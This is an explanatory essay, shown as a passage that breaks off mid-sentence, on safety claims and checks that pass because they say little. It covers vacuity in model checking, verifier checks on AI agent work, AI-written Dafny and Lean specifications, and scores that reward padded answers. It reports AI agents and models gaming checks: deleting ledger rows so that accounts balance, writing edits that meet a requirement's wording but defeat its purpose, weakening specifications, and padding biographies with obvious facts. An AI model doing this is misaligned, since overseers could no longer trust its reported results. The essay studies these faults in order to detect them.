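# Safety claims that are true because they say little

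## How a claim can be true and say almost nothing

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system will not, or probably will not, cause some kind of harm. Companies make such claims when they release a model, and outside evaluators make them after testing one. A typical example is "The model produced no harmful output in our tests." A claim like this can be accurate and reassure most readers while telling them almost nothing about the risk of harm. This can happen in at least three ways.

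The sentence "The model produced no harmful output in the tests" is true if nobody ran any tests, because then there was no output at all. This is a *vacuous truth*, a statement of the form "if A then B" or "every A is B" that is true because there is no case of A. Here, an A would be an output from the tests.

Suppose instead that the company ran thousands of tests, but counted an output as harmful only if it contained a complete and correct recipe for a nerve agent, with quantities, in a single reply. Almost every model would pass under that definition. The company's statement would then be a *low-content claim*, one that excludes few possibilities and so would be true in almost any situation.

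Or suppose the definition is sensible and the tests are real, but the tests are all short questions, while the danger lies in what the model does over hours of unsupervised work on a company's servers. The testers get a clean result, meaning they observed no harmful or dangerous behaviour, but they would have got one from an unsafe model too. The result is *non-discriminating evidence*, meaning it is about as probable if the safety claim is false as if it is true.

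One evaluation can have all of these faults, but each needs a different fix. An empty test suite needs tests, a definition that almost nothing meets needs broadening, and tests that an unsafe model would pass need replacing with harder ones.

### Why "every A is B" is true when there are no As

In full, the claim about the model is "for every x, if x is an output from our tests, then x is harmless." In standard logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so the claim is false only if some output from the tests was harmful. If there were no outputs, there is no counterexample, and the claim is true because every statement that is not false is true in this logic.

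By the same reasoning, "every output from our tests was harmful" is also true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition* gives a similar example: in contemporary logic, "all unicorns have horns" and "no unicorns have horns" are both true. We can therefore check for vacuous truth by asking whether the opposite claim would also be true, since both can be true only if there were no cases.

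Aristotle and the logicians who followed him took "Every S is P" to be false when there are no Ss. The modern reading, which counts it as true, probably dates from the late nineteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition*. Most English speakers still tend to hear the sentence as requiring some Ss. Logicians usually defend the modern reading by saying that their notation serves the purposes of logic and need not capture every nuance of English, and that anyone who wants to assert that Ss exist can add a separate clause. A safety claim can be fixed in the same way. For example, "We ran 4,000 tests, and no output was harmful" cannot be vacuously true, because it states that tests were run.

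There are also good reasons to allow claims that apply to no actual cases. Scientists often want to state a generalization before they know whether anything falls under it. Pima Open's *Module 3*, a textbook chapter on Aristotelian logic, gives the example of a rule about deserters, whose purpose is to ensure that there are none. AI policy has similar rules, such as "We will not release any model that can copy itself to outside servers." Ideally, no such model would ever exist, and the statement would be vacuously true. Vacuity becomes a problem when readers mistake the statement for a report on cases that somebody examined. Engineers who verify hardware and software have run into this problem often enough to develop automatic vacuity detection.

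### Measuring content

The easiest way to see how much a claim says is to look at what it excludes. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) built a numerical theory on that idea in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* treats their theory as the natural starting point for the subject. Their running example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female, and young or old. Each person fits one of four descriptions, so the community has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible states. "The first resident is female" excludes 32 of them. "The first resident is a young man and the second is a young woman" excludes 60 and leaves only 4. A sentence that denies one complete description of the community excludes 1 state and leaves 63. It isn't empty, because it could be false, but no sentence that could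 be false excludes less.

To get from lists of states to amounts, Carnap and Bar-Hillel give each state a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. They write *m* for the total weight of the states that a sentence leaves open, which works as the sentence's probability before any evidence comes in. They then define two measures:

- cont = 1 − *m*, the weight of everything that the sentence excludes;
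- inf = −log₂ *m*, an amount in bits.

If all 64 states have equal weight, "the first resident is female" has *m* = 1/2 and an inf of 1 bit. The sentence that leaves 4 states open has *m* = 1/16 and an inf of 4 bits. The sentence that excludes only one state has an inf of about 0.02 bits.

They needed two measures because their intuitions about amounts of information conflicted. When a listener learns a series of independent yes-or-no facts, cont rises by 1/2 with the first, 1/4 with the second and 1/8 with the third, although each fact seems equally informative. Inf rises by 1 bit each time. Inf is therefore more convenient for comparing claims, and *content* here means minus log₂ of a claim's prior probability, the probability it had before the evidence in question.

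| Prior probability of the claim | Share of probability it excludes | Content in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 6.6 |

A claim that was 99 percent likely to be true has about 1/460 of the content of a claim that was 1 percent likely. A claim also loses content quickly when a speaker adds alternatives. Carnap and Bar-Hillel tabulate this loss for independent statements worth 1 bit each, joined by "or". Two such statements joined together have about 0.4 bits of content, and ten have 0.0014.

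The philosopher Karl Popper argued from the 1930s onward that the more content a claim has, the less likely it is to be true. For example, "It will rain on Friday and it will be fine on Saturday" has more content than "it will rain on Friday", and is less likely to be true because it can be wrong in more ways. Popper concluded that scientists who want theories with more and more content cannot also aim for high probability. This matters for safety because "very probably true" sounds like praise, but the easiest way to make a safety claim more probable is to reduce what it claims.

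Popper also used the orbits of planets to separate two ways of claiming less. Someone who starts with "All heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in circles" claims less by narrowing the subject to planets, and less still by loosening "circles" to "ellipses". A company can weaken a safety claim in the same two ways. It can narrow the range of situations, from all conversations to single questions in English, or loosen the standard, from "no dangerous detail" to "no complete recipe". Either change makes the claim easier to satisfy, and a reader who sees only the headline may not notice it.

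High content alone does not make a claim good. A contradiction excludes every possible state, so its inf is infinite, but it is, as Carnap and Bar-Hillel put it, "too informative to be true". Any rule that rewards content therefore has to penalise error too. The measure also depends on a prior. In the census, the weights come from the structure of a tiny artificial language, but no such language exists for "this model is safe to deploy". Somebody has to supply the prior from experience with similar systems or from judgement, and the result in bits is only as reliable as that prior. Popper thought that any scale ranking all statements would contain something arbitrary. But if one claim logically implies another and not the reverse, the stronger claim has at least as much content under any prior.

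Low content also differs from vacuous truth. The claim "every output in our tests was harmless" is vacuously true if there were no outputs, but to someone who doesn't yet know whether the tests took place, it may still rule out many possibilities and carry several bits. "Every output was either harmful or not harmful" carries zero bits however many tests there were.

### Evidence and the likelihood ratio

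Content belongs to a claim. How far a result supports the claim is a separate matter, and the standard measure of it is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the claim is true) ÷ P(result, if the claim is false)

Under Bayes' rule, the basic formula for revising probabilities, the odds after seeing the result are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

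Suppose an auditor puts the odds that a model is safe for some use at 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The auditor's tests come out clean 90 percent of the time for a safe model (graders sometimes raise false alarms) and 30 percent of the time for an unsafe one. A clean result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, which raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. If the tests had flagged harmful output, the ratio would have been 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or one seventh, and the odds would have dropped to 3 to 7, or 30 percent.

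If the auditor uses easier tests, which unsafe models pass 90 percent of the time, just as safe ones do, the ratio for a clean result is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and the auditor's estimate stays at 75 percent. A bad result wouldn't change the estimate either, since its ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1. Repeating such tests doesn't help, because a long run of clean trials can support a low failure rate only if each trial had a real chance of exposing a failure.

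In *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) describes friends who admired Marx, Freud and Adler. They were struck by how much those theories could explain, and once converted they saw confirmations everywhere. "Whatever happened always confirmed it," Popper writes of such a theory. But an event that a believer would have counted as confirmation whichever way it went cannot raise the odds that the theory is true. A theory that fits any event also excludes very little, so Popper's example combines two faults that can occur separately.

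Suppose a company claims that "in its first year, fewer than one in ten million conversations with this model will yield usable instructions for a weapon," and that informed people would have given this a probability of 1 percent in advance. The claim has 6.6 bits of content, and a buyer or regulator would very much like to know whether it is true. The company supports it with a demonstration in which the model answers twenty questions about gardening. Any current model would do that, whatever its rate of weapons instructions, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the claim's probability is still 1 percent. A bold claim can nevertheless seem more credible because evidence of this sort appears on the same page.

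A claim can also have conclusive evidence but almost no content. A single observed refusal proves that "the model sometimes refuses a request," but anyone familiar with commercial chatbots would learn almost nothing from the claim.

### What low content is not

Low content is easy to confuse with several other defects, of which falsehood is the simplest to distinguish. "No user will ever get this model to produce dangerous information" rules out a great deal, so it has high content even if a user succeeds and proves it false. Carnap and Bar-Hillel state that a false sentence can be highly informative in their sense.

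The word "vague" can mean "unspecific", but philosophers mostly reserve it for terms with borderline cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains. A man of 1.8 metres, for example, is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no further measurement would settle it. A general term covers many things but need not be vague. "Prime number" is general, yet it has no borderline cases. The claim "The model's error rate is below 99.9 percent" is also exact, but it excludes almost nothing. "The model is robust against attack" is vague, because nobody could confidently classify some degrees of robustness, but it clearly excludes a model that fails against the first crude attack.

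The two defects often occur together, and both make a speaker less likely to be wrong. In *Vagueness*, Bertrand Russell (1923) observed that a vague belief is more likely to be true than a precise one because more possible facts would verify it. Someone who believes that a man is tall is more likely to be right than someone who believes that he is between 6 ft 2 in and 6 ft 3 in. This is arguably due as much to the width of the range as to its blurred edges, since "between 6 and 7 feet" would also be safer than the one-inch range. But Russell adds that precision often makes a true belief more useful. For example, a glass of safe water looks the same to the naked eye as one full of typhoid bacilli, so a drinker needs the more precise belief that a microscope makes possible.

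A claim can also be informative but irrelevant to safety. "The developer trained the model on exactly 16,384 chips" has plenty of content because it rules out many other possible numbers, but it has no bearing on whether the model will help someone build a weapon. Measuring content in bits doesn't account for relevance, so a long report can contain a lot of information without helping to answer the safety question.

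That leaves deception, which depends on what the speaker knows and intends. The most useful account here comes from a work in the philosophy of language, *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), which proposes that people in conversation normally expect one another to follow certain maxims. The maxim of Quantity is "Make your contribution as informative as is required" for the purposes of the exchange. The maxims of Quality forbid saying what one believes to be false or lacks adequate evidence for.

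These maxims can clash. In one of Grice's examples, a man planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." He needs more detail than that, but the speaker doesn't know the town and would have to name one without evidence. The vague answer is honest, and it doesn't mislead the listener, who can work out that the speaker doesn't know more.

Listeners assume that speakers are following Grice's maxims, and the conclusions they draw from that assumption can be false even when every word is true. Anyone who reads "the model produced no harmful output in our tests" will assume that there were tests and that they could have turned up something harmful, but the sentence can be true even if neither is the case. Grice notes that a speaker who breaks a maxim quietly is liable to mislead. A company might find that its model gives dangerous answers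 to chemistry questions, yet publish only that the model produced no harmful output on questions about cooking and travel. That statement is true, but it is deceptive because the company knows about the chemistry results and expects readers to assume that there was nothing else worth reporting.

Sometimes the omission is too obvious to mislead. In Grice's best-known case, a teacher recommends a pupil for a philosophy post by writing only that his English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader infers that the teacher thinks poorly of the pupil's philosophy, because the teacher must know more than that and must know that the reader wants to hear it. Readers of a safety report can seldom make this kind of inference. They may not know which tests the company ran or what it found, so they cannot tell whether an uninformative statement reflects ignorance, caution or omitted bad results.

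## Checks that pass because there is nothing to check

Model checking is an automatic way to verify the design of a chip or a program. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with the possible steps between them, and writes a specification of how it should behave. A program called a model checker then checks whether every possible run of the system meets the specification.

If a run breaks the specification, the model checker outputs that run, which the engineer can use to find the bug. If no run does, most tools output only the verdict, as Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman observe in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* The engineer then has nothing to inspect, although the pass may be due to a mistake in the specification or the description of the system.

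The standard example is the specification "every request is eventually granted", for a device that controls access to something shared, such as a memory bus. If an engineer describes the rest of the chip wrongly, so that no request ever reaches the device, then no request goes ungranted. The specification is vacuously true and passes however badly the device works. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) point out in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* that the device's surroundings alone guarantee the result, so any other device in its place would pass too.

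Beatty and Bryant (1994) called this problem "antecedent failure" in *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology*, their verification of an existing 16-bit microprocessor. The antecedent, or "if" part of the statement, never holds. In a 1997 paper that Gurfinkel and Chechik quote, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa wrote that typically 20 percent of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They wrote that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. The 20 percent figure summarises one laboratory's experience, but it comes from engineers who worked on industrial designs.

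### Replacing "granted" with "false"

Beer and colleagues also gave the problem an exact definition. A specification passes vacuously if an engineer could replace some part of it with any other formula and it would still pass. There are infinitely many possible replacements, but usually the engineer needs to try only one:

1. Run the model checker on "every request is eventually granted." Suppose it passes.
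2. Replace "eventually granted" with "false". The specification now requires something impossible after every request, so it can hold only if there are no requests.
3. Run the model checker again. If the new version also passes, no request ever occurs and the first pass was vacuous. If it fails, the model checker outputs a run that contains a request. The original specification passed, so the device must eventually grant that request, and the engineer has an example of the system doing what it should.

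"False" is enough because it is the hardest replacement to satisfy in that position, so a specification that passes with "false" would pass with anything there. For the "if" part, the hardest replacement is "true", which turns the specification into "at every moment, a grant will eventually follow." The engineer can test each part of the specification this way. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes the general approach as mutating the formulas, or deliberately changing them, to assess the quality of a specification.

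The shortcut can go wrong when the same part occurs twice. "If the alarm is on, it will still be on at the next step" becomes trivially true if "the alarm is on" changes to "true" in both places or to "false" in both. Gurfinkel and Chechik also describe a problem with the definition itself. Adding an irrelevant label to the model, without changing how the system behaves, can turn a vacuous pass into a non-vacuous one, because the label makes new replacements possible. They propose a definition that avoids this. Checking it takes a lot of computation in general, but no more than ordinary model checking for many specifications used in practice.

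The engineers' definition covers more than vacuous truth. Consider a device that grants access every ten cycles, whether or not anybody has asked. "Every request is eventually granted" still passes if "request" is replaced with "true", so this counts as a vacuous pass even if there are many requests and the device grants them all. An engineer might be happy with that design. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) cite studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. Beer's "always" therefore seems too strong for the broader definition. They recommend looking for a narrower fault, an extension of antecedent failure to sequences of events. In their experience, that fault always indicated a problem, and detecting it added almost nothing to the running time.

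Some specifications are empty whatever system they describe. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) reports a survey in which people who knew temporal logic translated English requirements into formulas. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds a vehicle's speed would go over 100 and stay there for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic wrote, in effect, "at some time in the first 30 seconds, if the speed is over 100, it stays over 100 for 20 seconds." Every car satisfies this. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, as with a parked car, the "if" part is false at that moment and the formula is true. Otherwise the speed is over 100 for the whole 30 seconds, which includes the required 20. The formula has zero bits of content,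 and software can detect that without any model of the car. The request specification, by contrast, is sensible and passes vacuously only on certain systems.

Engineers can also keep the specification fixed and change the system, a method Chockler and colleagues describe, known as coverage. Suppose a system receives one request and then issues two grants. Removing either grant would leave the specification true, so the specification doesn't depend on either one alone. The specification may need to require exactly one grant per request, or the second grant may be a deliberate backup. Coverage finds the parts of a system that the specification doesn't constrain, and the engineer has to decide whether the specification should constrain them.

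### Checks on the work of AI agents

In most current agent software, a step ends when the AI agent reports that it has finished. A safer design has a separate check that the agent cannot edit. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) built software of this kind in *Bounded Loops*, with a catalogue of 69 tasks in areas such as law, finance, medicine and programming. Each task has its own check, and none of the checks uses an AI model. The researchers then tested whether the checks worked.

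One task was to repair a set of accounts. The check required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, because debits and credits would both be zero and no transaction would lack a category. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but nothing enforced them. A reviewer reading the check line by line would find nothing wrong, because both conditions are correct. The fix was to require that all the original transactions remain.

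Another check was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched the document for citations to a list of known law reporters (the series in which courts' decisions appear) and compared each one with its reference data. When the authors tested it, the invented case *Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100* passed because its reporter was not on the list. The search found no citations, and therefore no invalid ones. The check was weakest where users most needed it, because an invented citation is especially likely to name a reporter that the list lacks.

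To find such faults systematically, Bhardwaj and colleagues took finished work that a check had accepted, damaged it, and ran the check again. The damaged copies are called mutants, and a good check should reject them. Simple programs made some by emptying a file or replacing its text with filler. Five AI agents, which saw each task's purpose but not its check, made others by writing edits that met the requirement's wording but defeated its purpose. One edit kept the heading of a required contract clause but negated the obligation under it.

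The paper reports 47 defects in checks that had already passed review and shipped. In 20 cases a check accepted damaged work, and in 14 more it still did so after a partial fix. Two checks rejected good work, and 11 reported that they couldn't run when they should have rejected the work. The paper classes all 47 as vacuity, but the last 13 checks didn't accept anything, so 34 is a better count of checks that passed when they should have failed.

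After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 damaged copies. The authors had used the same kinds of damage to find the faults they repaired, so a score of zero was likely whether or not the checks could catch anything else. The authors then stopped changing the checks and tried new kinds of damage, which kept the structure of the work but removed its content. The checks accepted 14 of 60 of these damaged copies (23.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 14 to 35 percent). One check passed a data-processing agreement that had every required heading and no text under any of them. The authors had already repaired this fault in a check on operating instructions, but not in three similar checks.

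The first count was 21 of 67, but seven of the copies labeled as damaged turned out not to break the requirement they were meant to break. One task, for example, forbade fixed pauses in test code. Deleting the contents of every function also deleted the pauses, so the copy correctly passed the check.

The authors wrote the checks, chose the kinds of damage and made the repairs, so these figures describe their own code. They acknowledge that neither zero nor 23.3 percent is an estimate for agent software in general. They also report that 14 of their 2,811 test functions could pass because a collection was empty. One was a security test meant to check that no tool available to the agent accepts a file path, and it still passed when they disabled all the tools. The 38 mutants written by AI agents included no acceptable work, so "no false rejections" in the results table would also have been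 vacuously true, and the authors wrote "not measured" instead.

### Checks that rely on the subject's own answer

Requiring that something exist before checking it would fix the empty ledger, but not a second class of fault, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call self-attestation. A check is self-attested if the thing being checked controls the value the check reads. The clearest example is a check that relies on an agent's own statement that it has finished.

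The authors found less obvious cases in their own software. One rule required a written reason for every pass, but the software checked whether the reason was blank by using an operation that the reason object could redefine, as Python allows. A blank reason could therefore return the text "looks-fine" when tested, and the pass went through without an explanation. Another case was an installer test that used a stand-in for the user's copy of Python. The stand-in accepted every installation, while many real systems would have refused, so the test passed and the installer failed for users.

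In both cases the thing being checked existed, so requiring it to exist would have changed nothing. The remedy is to get the answer from something it does not control. For the written reason, that meant using Python's built-in operation instead of the object's own version, and for the installer, it meant making the stand-in reject whatever a real system would reject.

These faults were in the code that reads the agents' work, so damaging more of that work would not have revealed them. Two commercial AI agents found them in an audit. The authors confirmed each one by hand but did not add them to the 47 or estimate how common such faults are.

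### Specifications written by AI

Language models now write many specifications, and Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues (2025) report in *LASA* that models asked to write security properties for chips often produce vacuous ones. None of the eleven earlier tools in their comparison checked for this. Their own tool uses rules from the model-checking literature, including the replacement test, to find and discard vacuous properties.

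Software has a similar problem. In the programming language Dafny, a programmer can attach a postcondition to a piece of code that states what must be true when the code finishes. A verifier then tries to prove that it always will be. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 simple programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of 1,640 attempts. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 percent had no postcondition at all, and only 1.9 percent had one that referred to a separately defined specification. For a program without a postcondition, the verifier proves properties such as termination, but not that the program gives the right answer.

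The 94.7 percent figure is more informative, because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues also say the published method is not at fault. Its example prompt contains no postconditions and relies on tests that run later. They object to summarising such a method by the share of programs that the verifier accepts.

Adding a weak postcondition does not solve the problem. In one example from *DafnyCert (2026)*, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. This claim is low in content but not vacuous, because the specification does apply to the program's result. The paper counts a specification as weak if two programs that both satisfy it give different outputs for the same valid input. Here, one program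 could return 0 and another 7. Anyone can verify and run both programs without trusting the tool that found them. Some specifications leave a choice open on purpose, so a person still has to decide whether the weakness matters.

Weak specifications may be much more common than empty ones. *Re:Form (2025)*, a study of language models trained to write Dafny, analysed 115 failures. Sixty involved specifications weaker than the correct one, 51 involved specifications the verifier could not prove, and only four involved trivial ones. These figures are compatible with the HumanEval result because models had to produce different things under the two methods. They suggest that a filter for trivial specifications would miss most of the harm.

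A specification can also look strong because the proof assumes too much. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, lets users assume a statement without proving it. Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) warn in *Fewer Assumptions by Design* that relying on unproven assumptions weakens what a verified specification guarantees. They found that an AI agent with carefully written instructions could produce strong specifications for one difficult data structure while assuming little.

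### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Lean is a language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs so that a computer can check them. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that a proof establishes its formal statement. As Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, the kernel does not check that the formal statement matches the original problem in English. It has no access to what the writer meant, so a correct proof can establish something other than what the writer intended.

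One study examined five sets of Lean problems used to test AI systems, along with later versions of those sets, about 10,000 problems in all. Automatic tools produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, the tools could prove an error, such as a false theorem or hypotheses that no case could satisfy. Because many problems appear in several versions, these numbers do not give an error rate. In one problem, the hypotheses required a sequence to have no period shorter than *N*, but Lean's definition made it trivial to prove that a shorter one existed. The hypotheses contradicted each other, and anything follows from a contradiction, so an AI system could "solve" the problem without doing the intended mathematics.

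Other statements are true because their conclusions have no content. *Lean-GAP (2026)*, a collection of graduate algebra problems, lists several such patterns that Lean accepts. A theorem may conclude only "true", or "P or not P", or that some object exists, with no conditions on the object. Similarly, if a file defines its central concept as "true", every theorem that ascribes the concept to something holds automatically, even though the theorem looks normal.

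The fault can also be as small as a change in word order. *The Faithfulness Gap (2026)* uses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as an interval including its endpoints, attains a maximum. This means there is a point where the function is at least as high as it is everywhere else. Suppose a translator instead writes that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high. That is trivially true, because the two points can be the same. Lean would accept a proof of either version, so its acceptance would not show which one the translator had written.

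Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, detect some of these faults with a method much like replacing "granted" with "false". They replace a proved theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and check whether Lean still accepts the proof. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. They developed the test after finding a theorem about the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics, with contradictory hypotheses. An AI model had compared an English translation of the theorem with the original and judged it faithful. The test won't catch a contradiction that the proof didn't use, or a conclusion that is too weak.

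Mei and Douglas therefore combine it with AI review and numerical tests of the formulas. On 471 statements about special functions, 4.8 percent of those the combined method accepted were wrong, compared with 15.7 percent of those GPT-5.5 accepted on its own. But the combined method also flagged 45 percent of the correct statements, compared with 18 percent for GPT-5.5. Mei and Douglas accept the extra false alarms because they would rather recheck a correct statement than admit a wrong one to a library that other proofs will use.

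Some researchers try to prevent the problem through the instructions they give the AI. The prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing (2026)* calls wrong, vacuous or trivially true statements the "#1 failure mode" of translating mathematics into Lean. It forbids the AI to weaken a theorem to make it provable. If the AI gets stuck, it should keep the statement faithful to the original mathematics and write "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

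Even a careful translation can repeat an error from its source. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56 (2026)*, a mathematics paper with a Lean formalization, describes several checks against empty or mistaken definitions. In one check, an AI agent failed to prove a result in higher dimensions but found wrong claims in the material taken from two published sources. One claim was an accurate Lean translation of a published statement that was itself wrong, and the other did not match its source. The mathematicians then proved the sources in Lean one by one so that they no longer had to assume them. They regard the result as strong evidence for their theorem, but not as a substitute for their own analysis.

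## Vague and withheld answers under honesty training

A language model's answer can be true because it says too little, just as a specification can pass because it requires too little. Developers who penalise false statements may encourage such answers, because a model can make fewer false statements by refusing to answer, using vaguer wording or mentioning only what nobody would dispute, as well as by getting more facts right.

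In *TruthfulQA* (2022), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans collected 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model that replied "I have no comment" to every question would have scored 100 percent for truth. They therefore scored informativeness separately, and also reported how many answers were both true and informative.

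### Long answers padded with safe facts

A pair of scores like this suits an answer of a sentence or two. A biography makes dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so researchers usually measure its *factual precision*, the share of its claims that a reference source supports. A program splits the text into short claims and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that a model can easily raise this percentage without offering more knowledge. A biography of Joe Biden that says ten times that he is human would score 100 percent. When they asked a chatbot for obvious facts about the footballer Adil Rami, it wrote that he was a professional football player, was part of a football squad and played in a football league.

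They then trained models to write like this. From a handful of examples, they generated two sets of biographies, one full of obvious facts and the other full of repetition, and fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B on each. They scored the results with FActScore, a widely used measure of factual precision, both with and without their own filter, Core.

| Biographies by Mistral-7B | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
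|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |

GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2 percent after the training in obvious facts, well above the score for Mistral's ordinary biographies. With Core, it scored 0.68 percent.

Core works between the splitting and the checking, and decides which claims count:

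1. The user lists claims that are true of almost any subject. For biographies these include "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous".
2. A language model estimates how probable each claim in the text is, given each item on that list. The claim's weight is minus the logarithm of the highest of these probabilities. This is the measure of content defined earlier, with the list supplying the prior, so "Rami is a person" weighs almost nothing.
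3. Another model finds pairs of claims in which one implies the other. Core may keep only one claim from each pair, which removes most repetition.
4. Core picks the permitted set of claims with the greatest total weight, leaving out those that the list already implies. The usual check then runs on that set.

The weights also prevent a text from scoring well by listing every alternative. If a text says that a coin landed both heads and tails, an ordinary splitter produces "it landed heads" and "it landed tails", one of which must be true. Core keeps the combined claim because it is less probable than it would be if the two parts were independent, and since that claim is false, the text scores zero.

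In a further test, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and added obvious or repetitive sentences at the end. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but this never happened with Core.

The filter depends on the models that judge probability and implication, and Jiang and colleagues do not expect it to stop every trick. The final score is also still a percentage, so a biography with one substantial, correct sentence could score 100 percent. For this reason, some later measures, such as F1@K, also count how many facts an answer provides.

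### Choosing how accurate an answer should be

Users differ in whether they would accept a few errors in exchange for more detail. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, tried to let the user choose. The user asks for a biography and states what share of its claims must be correct, and the model should then include as much as it can while meeting that requirement.

To create training examples, the researchers had Mistral-7B write a biography and GPT-4 split it into separate facts. They asked Mistral whether each fact was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. They then deleted the least confident facts one by one until the rest met the required level, and GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into a paragraph. Editing biographies of 450 people to levels from 10 to 100 percent produced 3,302 training examples. The test used biographies of 183 other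 people. The table shows how often the output met the required level.

| Required share of correct claims | No instruction | Instruction only | Instruction and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Telling the untrained model to be accurate made no useful difference. When users asked the trained model for an entirely correct biography, it wrote one 23.6 percent of the time. Such a biography also meets the 80 percent requirement, so asking for 100 percent accuracy was a better way to reach 80 percent than asking for 80. This suggests that the model had not learned to adjust its accuracy smoothly to the level requested.

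Gong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of facts. The trained model did slightly better than instructions alone. At about 90 percent accuracy, for example, it gave more facts. At the strictest setting, it still gave some information, whereas neither alternative produced an error-free biography.

The value of that information is harder to judge. Deleting the facts a model is least sure of tends to leave the ones that are easiest to get right, and the method doesn't check whether those are worth telling. The paper also defines informativeness in two ways. In the introduction, it is the number of supported statements relative to length, while in the section on metrics it is the number of all statements, "whether correct or not". A false sentence makes a biography more informative under the second definition, and an obvious sentence of the kind that Core removes does so under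 both.

### The confidence at which answering pays

With short factual questions, the incentive to stay silent can be worked out exactly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs *L* points. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, then answering earns on average

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*),

which is more than 0 only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970 for recognition systems that could reject an input. An error penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9.

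Abstaining on everything is the best policy when no question reaches the threshold. Imagine a test on which a model is right 95 percent of the time on the easier half of the questions and 65 percent of the time on the harder half. Its average score per question depends on the penalty:

| Policy | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 | *L* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −5.20 |
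| Answer only the easier half | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.28 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model can tell the two halves apart, silence is its best policy only when *L* exceeds 19. A model that cannot tell them apart must treat every answer as 80 percent likely to be right, so silence is best once *L* exceeds 4. In general, the threshold for such a model is *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is its average accuracy. A harsh penalty therefore produces useful caution only in a model that can recognise which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

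### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalize errors. When *L* is 0, the threshold is also 0, and any guess is worth making. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that this is a main reason models still state falsehoods with confidence.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces the first cause of false answers to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. A fact such as an obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not memorised it can only produce a plausible date. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about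 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce these errors, for example by teaching the model to say "I don't know". But developers choose between versions of a model partly by their accuracy on well-known tests, and those tests treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that only WildBench gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. On WildBench's ten-point scale, "I don't know" may still score 3 or 4, below the 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors.

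They give a striking example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

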